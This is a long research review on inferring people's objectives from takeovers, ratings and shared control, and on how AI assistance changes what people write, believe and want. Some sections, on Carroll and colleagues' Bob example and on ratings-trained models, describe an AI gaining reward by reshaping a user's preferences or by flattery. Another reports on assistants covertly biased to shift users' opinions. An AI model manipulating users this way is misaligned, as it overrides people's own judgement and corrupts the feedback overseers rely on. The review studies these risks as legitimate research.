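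After a takeover, the supervisor reports how late they intervened on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash they failed to prevent (4). These levels determine which stretches of driving the software can compare. A takeover at level 3 means the errors added up to more than 3, while a stretch without a takeover at level 1 means they added up to less than 1, so the first stretch was worse. A takeover at level 1 can't be compared with a stretch without a takeover at level 3, because a supervisor who tolerates errors up to 3 may have let a bigger mistake pass. The software learns a cost for each action from the pairs it can rank.

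In one experiment, human supervisors trained cars on a simulated highway. With the new method, 34% of test drives ended early because the car crashed or left the road, compared with 85% for a standard method that only copies the supervisors' actions. Some of the improvement came from additional unsupervised drives; without them, 50% ended early. The supervisors' reports also helped, since 58% of drives ended early when the researchers replaced the reports with the target level of delay they had given the supervisors. The advantage over the standard method was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%).

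Zhu and colleagues also noticed that supervisors often reacted late of their own accord, sometimes because they were waiting to see whether the car would recover. This supports the idea that people's thresholds vary. But the method depends on people knowing how late they were, and they can't report errors they didn't notice.

The timing of a takeover may also help show what the person disliked. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method assumes that the robot's behaviour got worse at every step until the person intervened, and that the person's path afterwards was better than the robot's planned one at each of 30 matching points. It learns one scoring function from each assumption. The function learned from behaviour before the correction predicted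 the time of the intervention to within about a second on average. The function learned from behaviour afterwards was particularly good at identifying the person's goal.

The first assumption does not account for trust. If someone waits a long time before correcting the robot, the method treats the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse throughout that time, even if some steps were faultless. A version that allows the behaviour to improve before it declines seems more realistic, but it did worse on both tasks.

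Wang also adapted an earlier method, MILE, which models what the person expects the robot to do. The adapted version was less accurate than a combination of the two scoring functions, and its estimates of people's goals got worse for people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. This is weak evidence against modelling expectations, because Wang had to change MILE considerably for the comparison. All the tests used recorded corrections, so no robot changed its behaviour in response to the learned scores, and a loop like the one in the steering example could not form.

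### Why the same action can earn praise or punishment

Ratings seem to avoid some of these problems because the person doesn't have to push anything, but people may rate an action by comparing it with what the machine usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls this policy-dependent feedback, where a policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its actions.

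They asked people online to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square without crossing any green ones. After each step, people moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), but the dog's behaviour was programmed in advance. For two rounds, it either walked straight through the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated its first step.

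| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised it for the same step that everyone else punished. Their instructions hadn't changed, so a system that treats ratings as a fixed measure of what people want would misinterpret those ratings.

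MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is how well things turn out if the machine takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as usual, and V is how well they turn out if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the trainer. If the machine nearly always takes the worst one, the middle one gets a rating of about 5 (5 − 0). Once the machine nearly always takes the best one, the middle one gets about −5 (5 − 10), and the rating for the best one falls from 10 to 0. Similarly, a driver who gives a steering assistant lower marks after three months may be just as happy with it but expect more.

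The formula doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly. A dog that has always taken the detour should get a rating of about zero for taking it again, but this dog got the lowest mean rating. People may have been punishing it for failing to improve, though its mean wasn't significantly lower than that of the dog that had taken the best route. The experiment gives good evidence that ratings depend on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that they follow this formula.

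The researchers built COACH, a learning method that treats each rating as an advantage. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a rating of zero changes nothing, so the machine doesn't unlearn a good behaviour when the trainer stops praising it. COACH therefore accounts for the machine's own behaviour, provided that trainers judge correctly what the machine usually does. The researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends it to deep neural networks. However, COACH learns how to act without estimating a cost function that an engineer could use to predict what the person would want from a different machine.

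### Raters who see an AI's answer first

Developers train and test language models partly with human ratings, but long or technical outputs are hard to judge. Giving raters an AI assistant can make them more accurate, either because it provides evidence for them to weigh or because they adopt its answer. Adopting the answer also raises accuracy when the AI is right, so researchers need to look separately at the cases where it is wrong. If raters do better when the AI is right and no worse when it is wrong, they have gained accuracy. If they do worse when it is wrong, they have replaced some of their own judgement with the AI's.

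In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly and individual raters 75.1%, but raters did better than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. The researchers used those 280 sentences to compare nine kinds of help with no help.

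Showing raters only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. These raters didn't see the AI's verdict. When the verdict was right, they were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. This help seems to have made raters more accurate. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than raters without help.

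In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks. Its 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. In one assisted condition, Anthropic's Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer from three raters. The table shows the accuracy of these answers with and without help.

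| Kind of help | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes because two large effects nearly cancel. With Sonnet's suggestions, raters did better on questions Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and worse on questions it got wrong, which subtracted 5.6. The share of all questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with suggestions, so raters could correct far fewer of its mistakes.

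Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one, although they couldn't see which one Sonnet had ranked first. Raters' accuracy at recognising unsafe detailed plans also fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

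Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. They also used separate runs of the models to judge where each was right or wrong, so raters didn't always see the answer that had been judged. But Jain and colleagues assigned separate groups of raters to each kind of help and also found that an AI's verdict made people less accurate where it was wrong.

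How far people defer also depends on their view of AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors uncorrected. An unchanged label may therefore reflect the rater's trust in the AI as much as the label's quality.

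We can see when assistance displaces people's own judgement in all these tasks because they have correct answers, which preferences lack. The closest evidence for preferences comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Participants read quotes from community conversations, on topics such as vaccines, and chose which themes applied to each. The choice required interpretation, and unaided readers often disagreed. Some participants also saw themes suggested by a language model.

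The suggestions didn't save time, but in most conditions people who saw them felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared in the final labels. The language models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people working alone.

Some of the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, but even arbitrary suggestions could raise the score. Suppose 60% of people would choose answer A on their own, a model always suggests B, and three in ten people accept whatever it suggests. Only 42% will then choose A, so most people's answers will match the model's. Training the model on these ratings would strengthen its tendency to suggest B, and further ratings collected the same way would seem to confirm that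 people prefer B. As in the steering loop, agreement between the model and the people it helps would not be evidence that it had learned what they want.

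## Can working with an AI partner change what a person wants?

People can act differently with a machine's help and still want what they wanted before. To find out whether the help has changed the person, researchers need to remove it. Suppose a driver's fitted ratio of error weight to effort weight, *q*/*r*, is 4 when steering alone and 2 with a motor's help. If the ratio returns to 4 once the motor is off, the change depended on the help. If it is still 2 several weeks later, while drivers who never had the motor stay at 4, the experience has changed something about the driver.

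Even if a change in a driver's behaviour lasts, the driver may not want anything new, because people also keep beliefs, skills and habits. In the reaching experiment by Izawa and colleagues, people who had practised against an unpredictable force still moved differently after it became constant. A lasting change in behaviour is better evidence of a new preference than a temporary change is, but researchers still have to check what people have learned.

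The 2018 steering experiment can't show whether working with an AI partner changes what a person wants, because each person steered alone only once. Writing experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can ask people for their opinions after they stop using the assistant.

### Opinions after writing with an assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, about a second and a half after they paused. For about half of these writers, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good, and for the rest that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant.

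People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side it favoured. Their survey answers also shifted. After writing with the supportive assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the supportive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both less than half the 0.5 shift in what people wrote.

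Much of the change in the text therefore did not appear in the survey answers. Some writers probably accepted suggestions to save time, since those who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between text and opinion. Heavy use of a language model raised the share of essays taking a neutral position on whether money buys happiness by 68.9%, and the researchers concluded that these essays failed to convey what the writers thought.

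The smaller shift in the survey is harder to dismiss. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so few could have changed their answers to please the researchers. But participants took the survey within minutes of writing, and Jakesch and colleagues had no record of their opinions from before the task.

Two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues filled some of these gaps. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less, so new information can't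 explain the whole shift.

Attitudes moved even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none started out further from the assistant's position than the control group did, so comparing the two groups understates the shift.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling others straight afterwards.

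### Why suggestions might move an opinion

Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they just wrote, or work out what they think by reading it. The assistant's arguments may also still be fresh in their minds. That last effect should fade within hours or days, but people who have come to see the text as a statement of their own views might hold those views for longer.

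In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens during writing by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. Many had been planning a sentence when an AI suggestion appeared, then switched to judging whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than thinking of an argument. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People felt in control throughout because they could always edit the text.

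Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when the analysis excluded suggested text they had accepted. The link may partly reflect people's influence on the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had typed.

These results suggest that an assistant can influence which considerations a person thinks about. Someone who has just spent five minutes thinking about cyberbullying and none thinking about distant friends may judge social media more harshly, while still caring about both as much as before. Whether social media is good for society is also partly a question of fact. A writer who changes their answer may have changed only what Strohmaier and Messerli call a derived preference.

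People's choices under assistance can also conflict with what they say they want. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. People preferred the AI version 63% of the time, in just over half of those cases because it expressed their opinion better. Yet readers thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme views, an impression most of the writers had said they did not want to give.

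The writers may not have noticed that the AI made their opinions seem more extreme, or they may have accepted this in return for clearer and more informative text. Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to do this, and the warning had no reliable effect on their choices. This makes a trade-off more likely, although people given a general warning may still not notice which sentence overstates their view. When the researchers steered the AI towards keeping the writer's position, people accepted its text less often, which also fits a trade-off. People can make that trade-off without any change in their preferences.

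### How long do the effects last?

The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and the 2023 survey took place in the same session as the writing. The evidence on how long effects last comes mostly from conversations with chatbots that try to persuade people. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that such conversations reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

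Those effects lasted after the help ended, but they may be changes in belief rather than in what people want. Chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts, so people seem to have responded largely to what they took to be evidence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. Experiments with openly persuasive chatbots may therefore overstate the influence of everyday use, and so may the co-writing experiments, which gave everyone a set topic and a strongly biased assistant.

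Experiments on judgement have tested more directly how people perform without the AI after working with it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, most participants classified 60 tissue samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 without them. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. Warnings may work better in this task than in the writing experiments because people can check a recommendation against the colour of the cells. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that working with a biased AI made people more biased when judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or sad. Both experiments concern what people perceive, so even a lasting effect would not be a change in their preferences.

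*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides evidence more closely related to preferences. It reports that interacting with a language model temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns. It also cites an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and the change persisted when they later decided alone. But self-confidence is a belief about one's own ability, so a change in it could affect later choices without any change in values.

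### Programmers who won't work without AI

Months of working with AI might make people unwilling to do certain tasks without it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

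METR attributes this mainly to programmers expecting AI to save them more time than before. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in its first study to $50. An example shows how much these two changes could explain if preferences stayed the same. One programmer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A submitted task is equally likely to be done with or without AI, so one like this takes an average of 11 hours and earns $550. If the programmer would otherwise do the task in 2 hours with AI for no pay, submitting it adds nine hours on average and earns about $61 for each.

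A programmer who values their time at $100 an hour will therefore not submit the task. At the old rate, the extra hours would have brought in about $183 each, so the programmer would have submitted it. If AI saved no time, the task would take 20 hours with or without it, and submitting the task would make sense at both rates. The programmer values an hour at $100 in all three cases.

Some of the comments suggest a growing dislike of working by hand. One programmer compared working this way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Researchers could test for this dislike by asking people, before and after several months of using AI, how much pay they would want for tasks on which it saves no time. If people wanted more pay afterward, researchers would still need to check whether they had become slower at working by hand, because a loss of skill would also make the work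 less attractive.

Whatever its cause, this selection makes unaided behaviour a less reliable baseline. Programmers probably hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, so those tasks are missing from the record of their unaided work. METR believes this makes its estimate of the speed-up too low.

### When the machine can change the person's reward function

If machines can change what people want, designers have to decide which of a person's preferences a machine should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The ordinary version has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

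In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the reward function also depends on θ, the person's state of mind. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world, according to the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the chance that taking action *a* in state *s*, when the person is at θ, leads to state *s′* with the person at θ′. In this model, θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. So a driver who has only learned how a motor behaves may count as having a new reward function, even though their objective, in the sense used so far, is the same.

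A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a machine either shows a man called Bob conspiracy content or does nothing at each step. Bob dislikes such content at first, and the first showing scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the next showing scores 100. If the machine does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind.

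Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the machine maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment. The rewards from two showings add up to 0, from three to 100, and from ten to 800. When the machine plans over three or more steps, it therefore gets the highest total by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to be. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar goal, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

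The same incentive could arise when a machine shares the steering with a driver. With *r* at 1, the lowest cost the driver can reach alone is 0.8e² if *q* is 4 and 0.5e² if *q* is 1, where *e* is the initial error. A machine that made the driver less demanding, lowering *q* from 4 to 1, would therefore reduce the recorded cost by more than a third without steering any better.

Adding up rewards in this way also requires information that behaviour can't provide. As with the steering weights, behaviour depends only on the relative sizes of the rewards, so Bob's choices as a conspiracy theorist can't show whether he values each item at 100 or at 1. If he values each at 1, ten showings add up to −91, and the machine shouldn't show him any.

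### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the machine. The table shows what the machine would do with Bob over ten steps under each objective, depending on his state of mind at the start.

| Whose judgement counts | Bob starts out disliking the content | Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment, over all ten steps | Shows it | Shows it |
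| Bob at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Does nothing | Shows it |
| The later Bob, at the end | Shows it | Shows it |
| The earlier Bob, at the start | Does nothing | Shows it |
| Bob as he would have been without the machine | Does nothing | Shows it once, then stops |
| Bob at each moment, provided the machine doesn't influence him | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
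| Every Bob, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no machine | Does nothing | Does nothing |

People sometimes have good reasons to let an earlier self decide. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. Following her original request might be what she needs. But a machine that always obeys the earlier self can lock in that self's preferences. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and loses interest, the machine will draw him back in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then he may say that he wants the content.

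People can also want something that would make their later selves miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that kept acting on his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

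The later self has more experience, and people often understand what was good for them only afterwards. But if only the final judgement counts, the machine can do well by changing the person into someone who approves of the result. In Bob's case, the machine gains from doing this after a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive when developers train language models on ratings that people give after reading an answer, since flattery or sounding authoritative may win a higher rating.

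Limiting a system to planning one step ahead protects Bob if he starts out disliking the content, but it isn't safe in general. Such a system will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, while a system that plans further ahead may not. The limit also makes systems less capable of anything that takes time.

Judging the machine by what the person would have wanted without it avoids rewarding it for making the person easier to satisfy. But this standard also gives up improvements the machine could bring, like those a good teacher or therapist brings. Nor does it rule out harmful influence. The would-be poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so a machine following this standard would also push him. Designers would also need to know how a person would have developed without the machine, which may be impossible once machines are part of daily life.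 If values form through interaction, as Kanwal and Tran hold, it is unclear why that version of the person should have special authority.

Requiring every possible self to be at least as well off as he would be without the machine gives both the earlier and the later Bob a veto. Another advantage is that the rule compares each Bob's scores only with his own, so it doesn't matter whether the later Bob values an item at 100 or at 1. But the rule is so cautious that the machine can never show Bob anything, because each showing lowers the original Bob's score by 100.

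Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives have serious flaws. Some can reward undesirable influence, and others are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only choice they allow. They suspect there is no straightforward solution, but they expect people can build assistants that make acceptable trade-offs, as human helpers often do without a theory.

Preference scores don't show whether an influence is good. A patient might hate a robot's exercises at first and score them at −100, then score them at 100 after starting to feel the benefit. This case is mathematically the same as Bob's, so the two objectives under which Bob is never shown the content would also mean the exercises never start, and the two under which he is always shown it would mean they always start. Only an objective based on one chosen self can treat the two cases differently, and only because the designer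 has already decided that the later patient is a better judge than the later Bob.

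## How can a system learn a person's objective while it is helping?

A machine that supplies half of a steering correction can't infer from one response what the person wants. If *r* is 1, someone with a *q* of 4 who expects the machine to supply 0.5 of the correction supplies 0.4. So does someone whose *q* has fallen to 2 but who expects the machine to supply 0.4. Recording the same response a thousand times reduces the noise but doesn't separate the two explanations.

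### Changing the level of help

The machine can learn more by varying how much it helps. Suppose it supplies a share *a* of the correction and the person expects a constant fraction *c* of that help. In the one-step model, the share that the person supplies is then

h = g·(1 − c·a), where g = q/(q + 1)

Plotted against *a*, this is a straight line. Responses h₁ and h₂ at two levels of help, a₁ and a₂, fix the line and therefore both unknowns. The weight follows from

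g = (a₂h₁ − a₁h₂)/(a₂ − a₁)

| Person | Response at *a* = 0.25 | At *a* = 0.5 | At *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 4, expects all of the help | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| *q* = 2, expects 80% of it at every level | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| *q* = 2, expects 40%, then 80%, then 93% of it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first two people respond identically at the middle level but differently at the other two. A third level tests whether the weight is constant, because a response off the line means *q* or *c* has changed.

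The last row shows how the test can fail. This person underestimates weak help more than strong help, perhaps because weak help is harder to feel, yet responds exactly like the first person at all three levels. The test can also miss a changing weight. If someone predicts the machine correctly but their *q* falls from 2.9 to 1.8 to 0.5 as help increases, their responses also form a straight line. An analyst would then infer that they have a constant *q* of 4 and expect 20% too much help.

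Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that behaviour in one fixed environment isn't enough to identify a person's true objective. If the learner can choose the environments, it needs only a few experiments to recover as much of the objective as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are typically enough. Either they determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward explains the behaviour in both. The second result would be evidence that the objective had changed, but only if people know how each environment responds, which in the steering example means that *c* is 1.

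Asking people how much help they expect can fill this gap. Someone who supplies 0.4 and reports expecting 0.5 has a *g* of 0.4/0.5, so their *q* is 4. The report has to be precise, since answers of 0.45 and 0.55 would give a *q* of 2.7 and 8 respectively. Many people would find this hard to answer in numbers, and might do better if asked to show where the wheel would end up if they let go.

A later stretch with the motor off measures *g* directly, if people know it is off. Suppose someone's *q* is 4 without help, and they supply 0.4 when the machine supplies 0.5. If their *q* hasn't changed, they should report expecting 0.5 from the machine. If they report expecting 0.4, that would suggest their *q* has fallen to 2 during assistance. The unassisted stretch alone can't show this change, because it measures only what the person wants without help.

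Each level of help also has to last until people's behaviour settles. Small changes are less risky. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, derive a bound on how much performance a controller loses when it uses estimated costs under new dynamics. The loss grows in proportion to the change in dynamics and the error in the estimated costs. They assume that the true costs stay the same.

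### Re-estimating the person every second

Most adaptive controllers rely on an assumption about how the person treats the machine to estimate the weights in the person's cost function. Varga's answer to the chicken-and-egg problem does this by modelling person and machine as players in a linear-quadratic game. The device responds linearly to both players, and each player minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and efforts.

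The software first estimates the person's feedback gains, which measure how strongly the person responds to each kind of error. At every update, it multiplies the influence of older measurements by 0.985. The real-time version updates 25 times a second, so a measurement would lose half its influence in about 1.8 seconds. The software then searches for weights under which the person's and the machine's gains form a Nash equilibrium. Finally, it chooses the machine's weights so that the new equilibrium scores best on an overall objective set by the engineers.

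Varga simulated a road-maintenance vehicle on which the operator moves a mechanical arm while the automation steers. Halfway through a two-minute run, the weight the operator placed on the arm's error fell from 50 to 0.5, as might happen with fatigue or fog. A controller that adapted every second reduced the typical error to about a tenth of that with a fixed controller. Adaptation also improved tracking in plotted recordings of human joystick operation, but Varga left a study large enough to test the benefit for later.

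This method lets the weights change but assumes people always play the Nash equilibrium. In the simulation, the operator really did care less about error, so more help made sense. A patient who is slacking would show a similar drop in gain, and more help would lead them to do even less.

The weights may be ambiguous even when the equilibrium assumption is right. Varga notes that in practice the result can depend on where the search starts. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) gives an example with a simulated driver and steering assistant. One cost function that reproduces their steering assigns the driver a negative weight on one variable, as if the driver wanted it far from its target.

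### Learning with a measure of uncertainty

*Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) presents a method that estimates a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The method starts with a guess and an estimate of that guess's uncertainty, then updates both after every measurement.

The steering correction shows how this works. With *r* at 1, the person's best torque equals *q* times the error they expect to be left. Suppose the software starts with a *q* of 2, give or take 2, and allows for random variation of about 0.1 in torque. It then records a torque of 0.4 and a remaining error of 0.1. The update is

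new estimate = old estimate + K·(observed torque − predicted torque)

The predicted torque is 0.2. The factor *K*, which is larger when the old estimate is less certain, is 8 here. The estimate therefore rises to 3.6, and its uncertainty shrinks from 2 to 0.9. Further corrections bring the estimate closer to 4.

However, the person with a *q* of 2 who underestimates the machine produces exactly the same torque and remaining error. The software would estimate their *q* as 4 with less and less uncertainty, because that uncertainty accounts for noise in the data but not for a wrong assumption about what the person expects.

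Bianchin and colleagues apply this kind of update to many weights at once, assuming a Nash equilibrium and an objective that doesn't change within an episode. They fix one effort weight to set the scale. The software doesn't need to store earlier measurements. In a simulated game, they used 30 measurements to predict a player's behaviour over six seconds and drew a band around the predictions. With 99% confidence, no more than 5.3% of the trajectories possible under the software's model leave the band. This guarantee doesn't cover a person whose behaviour departs from that model.

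In a second simulation, the estimates stayed uncertain for positions the players rarely visited. An assistant that keeps errors small could have the same problem, since it would rarely see how the person responds to large ones.

*Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) drops the assumption of constant weights and bounds the error when the number of recordings is limited. It still relies on a Nash equilibrium.

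Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, reverse the approach of Bianchin and colleagues by taking the objective as known and fixed and inferring what the person believes about the robot. Their simplest simulated person ignores the robot. The robot's first strategy is the best response to this person, a second type of person responds best to that strategy, and so on up to five types. During the task, the software compares the actual movement with the one each type would produce and gives more probability to the types that match better.

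If the machine in the steering correction weights error and its own torque equally, the five types would supply 0.80, 0.72, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.67. The later types would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people built from the same five types. For a robot arm, the software identified the most common type in all three tests, but after a minute it gave one type a probability of 0.36 when the true figure was 0.83. If a real person's goal changed, the software would have to treat the new behaviour as a change in beliefs.

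### Preserving a person's natural variation

When people repeat a movement, their path varies more in the middle, where deviations do little harm, than near the target. In *Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control for Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Kille, Leibold and colleagues (2024) designed a controller to preserve this pattern. They first need a model of the person's costs and of the noise in their movements and perception. They then search for machine weights that keep the variation in the middle close to its natural level while making the end of the movement more accurate and consistent.

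In a simulation of moving a heavy handheld tool half a metre, the controller kept the variance halfway through the movement at 18.1 units, close to the 16.6 units when the simulated person moved it alone. A conventional controller reduced it to 9.3. The average error at the end fell from 15 mm to 0.03 mm. The design explicitly assumes that the person's costs and noise stay the same when the machine assists, so a change in either would make these predictions less accurate.

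The model also requires unassisted practice. Kille, Varga and Hohmann (2024) tried the procedure in *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience*. They recorded 75 movements by one person and fitted the model to 17 of them. The fitted model moved more slowly than the person, and its peak variance was about 25% too low. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) proposes estimating costs and noise together when several players act at once, which might reduce the need for unassisted recordings.

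A version of the controller has since done well with real people. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 people who moved a robot handle between targets without help, with a controller that restricted variation, and with one that preserved more of it.

| | No help | Restricting | Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak variance in path (cm²) | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
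| Time to settle at the target (seconds) | 2.64 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Error at the target (cm) | 2.35 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Both controllers improved performance about equally, but usability was significantly higher with the one that preserved variation. However, the restricting controller also resisted fast movement much more strongly during most of each movement, so people may simply have disliked the drag. The study also doesn't test whether costs stay constant, because the researchers used the same settings for everyone instead of fitting a model to each person.

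### Treating help as part of the context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate what a person prefers from the effects of the situation. Their example is a kitchen robot that should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. The person values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters only when it is hot. Their reward function is

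R(s) = θ₁·φ′₁(s) + θ₂·φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ represent lasting preferences. Each φ′ is a feature, such as distance from the stove, adjusted for the situation *s*. People compare two situations and say which one respects a given feature better, or that both respect it equally. The software learns the adjustments from these answers. It learns the weights separately, from which situation people prefer overall.

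With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn the effects of context indirectly. The researchers also had 12 people teach a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Participants rated the learned features as closer to their wishes after 50 questions per feature than after 25, with little further gain at 100. Only half of them shared the most common view of how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person.

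A steering assistant could treat its own level of help as context. A driver might worry less about small errors when a motor is ready to correct them, while valuing safety as much as before. The formula alone can't show whether the feature or its weight has changed, because doubling a weight and halving its adjusted feature gives the same reward. The separate questions and the fixed scale for features distinguish the two, but Forsey-Smerek and colleagues didn't test whether people can answer such questions about a machine's help.

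### Finding the optimum without inferring the cost

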